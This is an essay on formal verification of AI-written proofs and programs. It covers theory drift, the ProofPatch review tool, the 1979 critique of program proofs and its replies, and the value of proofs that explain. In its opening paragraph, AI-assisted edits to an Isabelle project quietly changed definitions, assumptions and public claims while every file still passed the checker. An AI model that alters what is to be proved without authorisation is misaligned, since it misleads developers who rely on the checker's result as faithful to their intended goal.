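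Small unauthorised changes can add up. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a 16-file project built with help from ChatGPT. Isabelle accepted every file, and none contained an unfinished proof or an added axiom. When the developers compared it with their original outline, they found that definitions, assumptions, boundary conventions and public claims had all changed. They call this *theory drift*. Each edit had seemed acceptable on its own, and the kernel had no record of what the developers had set out to prove.

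Somebody therefore has to reread a statement whenever its meaning changes. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for Lean that detects such changes. When a reviewer approves a statement, the tool stores a fingerprint of the statement and of every definition it depends on. Changing the notation or layout doesn't affect the approval, but changing a definition cancels the approval of every theorem that uses it. A reviewer can also lock a statement so that neither a person nor an AI can change it.

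Che and colleagues tested the tool on 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib versions, using 12,898 artificial approvals. It sent back 118 of them (0.9%) for another review. That is little work for one update, but if every approval independently had the same chance of being sent back at each update, about 60% would need another review at least once over 100 updates. The real figure is probably lower, because developers tend to change the same definitions repeatedly.

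Cheap AI repair removes most of the labour when the program is still correct and the requirement is the same. The user still has to pay for the computing and reread any statement that has changed. When the requirement changes, people have to decide what the new one should be, and the length of the proof doesn't affect that decision. For a proof as large as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody would want to spend another six billion tokens after every Mathlib update, so it makes sense to repair only the few theorems that broke.

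### The 1979 critique

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes the best-known case against proofs that nobody reads. It argues that a proof by itself does little to convince mathematicians of a theorem, and that they come to believe it as other people discuss the proof, rewrite it in their own terms, generalise the result and use it elsewhere. It describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. They remained deadlocked until a third group found another proof, which supported the American result.

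They add that proofs about programs never go through this process, because such proofs are "long and involved but shallow". Nobody sketches one on a napkin or interrupts a colleague to explain it. Users can therefore only believe such a proof blindly or not at all.

De Millo and colleagues were right that people wouldn't read these proofs, but checking a proof without reading it is now routine. This would have helped in the dispute between the topologists, because at most one of their proofs could have passed a sound kernel, and a failed attempt to formalise the other would have pointed to the faulty step. Asperti and colleagues reply that a proof has always served two purposes, to certify that a theorem is true and to explain why, and that a computer can take over the first. They cite W. D. Maurer's answer from 1979 that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. Leslie Lamport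 replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that he did not believe "a general election" should decide which.

The paper's other objections have aged differently:

| Objection in 1979 | Reply |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs are impossibly long. One of Ramanujan's conjectures would take 2,000 pages, even if set theory and basic analysis were assumed. | Asperti and colleagues point out that a proof can use earlier theorems, so nobody has to reduce it to the axioms each time. |
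| The requirement is informal, so the step from it to a formal specification must be informal too. | Maurer agreed. A program needs a formal proof and an informal check of the specification, and neither is enough alone. |
| Real specifications are huge and change daily. The payroll of the French railways had more than 3,000 pay rates. | This is still true of many systems, but developers can prove a few important properties and test the rest. |
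| A proof may not carry over to a program that differs by one line. | Much of it often does. The seL4 team has maintained and extended its proofs since 2009. |
| A specification is a useful check only if people write it independently of the program. | Nobody has refuted this, and it matters more when one AI writes both. |

They also predicted a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards. Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for run-time errors, because verified programs shouldn't have any. The warning still applies. The bug in Lean's runtime could have affected even the verified compression library, so a backup program should keep its checksums.

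"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) describes a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The paper insists that this message will never come, a forecast that has held up poorly. The imagined proof has about 67 lines for each line of code, which is only about three times the ratio for seL4, whose proof was finished 30 years later.

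Lamport later credited the paper with "some excellent observations", but thought it unfairly framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts with unrealistic hopes. He conceded there had been quite a few such enthusiasts. *Fetzer*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, agrees that people can't follow formal proofs of programs, but says this is not much to worry about.

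In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) looks back on the paper he co-wrote 40 years earlier. He admits to mixed feelings but stands by its main point, that a proof should explain as well as certify. He asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" One reader replied that random testing had found no bugs in CompCert's verified parts. The reader accepted that this doesn't prove the specification correct, but thought it clearly showed that verification improves software.

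### Proofs that explain

Lipton's best argument comes from mathematics. Gauss published seven proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, and mathematicians have since published more than 200. They would have had no reason to keep proving it if a proof only established that the theorem was true. Lipton also compares two solutions to the sphere-packing problem. Thomas Hales needed a formal proof to remove the last doubts about his solution in three dimensions. Maryna Viazovska's solution in eight dimensions was so clear that several people understood it within days, and within a week she and four others had used its ideas to solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

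The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a similar argument about AI in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has checked, but says that this is basically an appeal to authority, and that he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them. Mathematicians also come to understand a claim by trying to doubt it, and a certificate from Lean removes the doubt without providing that understanding. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can cross at no more than two.

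Anthropic largely agrees. It says a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can follow, and it published a written guide to its Fermat proof. But it argues that formal proofs may be the only way for mathematicians to keep up with the number of results AI produces.

For software, the loss is smaller. Someone who restores files from a backup wants them to be intact and gains nothing from knowing why the proof works. But the engineers who maintain the program need an explanation, because they have to predict which changes are safe. A few pages on the main invariants and the reasons for them would help these engineers more than a shorter formal proof.

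### Correct but badly made

In 2026, some engineers who write formal proofs raised the newer objection that code can pass the kernel's check and still be poor work. A definition may be correct but awkward to reason about. For example, a function that adds up a list can add the first number to the sum of the rest, or it can carry a running total along the list. Both give the same answer. A proof by induction follows the first version step by step, but for the second, the author usually has to prove an extra lemma about what happens when the total doesn't start at zero. An AI that makes hundreds of such choices badly can produce a correct program that is very hard to change.

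Locking the specification can make this worse. One user had arranged several theorems so that their proofs depended on one another, which made them needlessly difficult to prove. The AI wouldn't rearrange them, and spent more than 24 hours on an almost hopeless proof. Agents should therefore be free to propose changes to both the specification and the arrangement of theorems.

One could reply that ordinary software has the same problem and that the usual remedies work here too. Mathlib requires human review of every contribution, even though the kernel has already checked the proofs, and uses linters to catch many common faults automatically. Buzzard's verdict on the Fermat proof, that such AI-written work is now "robust enough to be built upon", is also encouraging.

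A buyer can ignore clumsy proofs unless they expect to modify the program. If they do, they can make a few harmless changes to the code before buying it and see how many proofs break and how long the repairs take.
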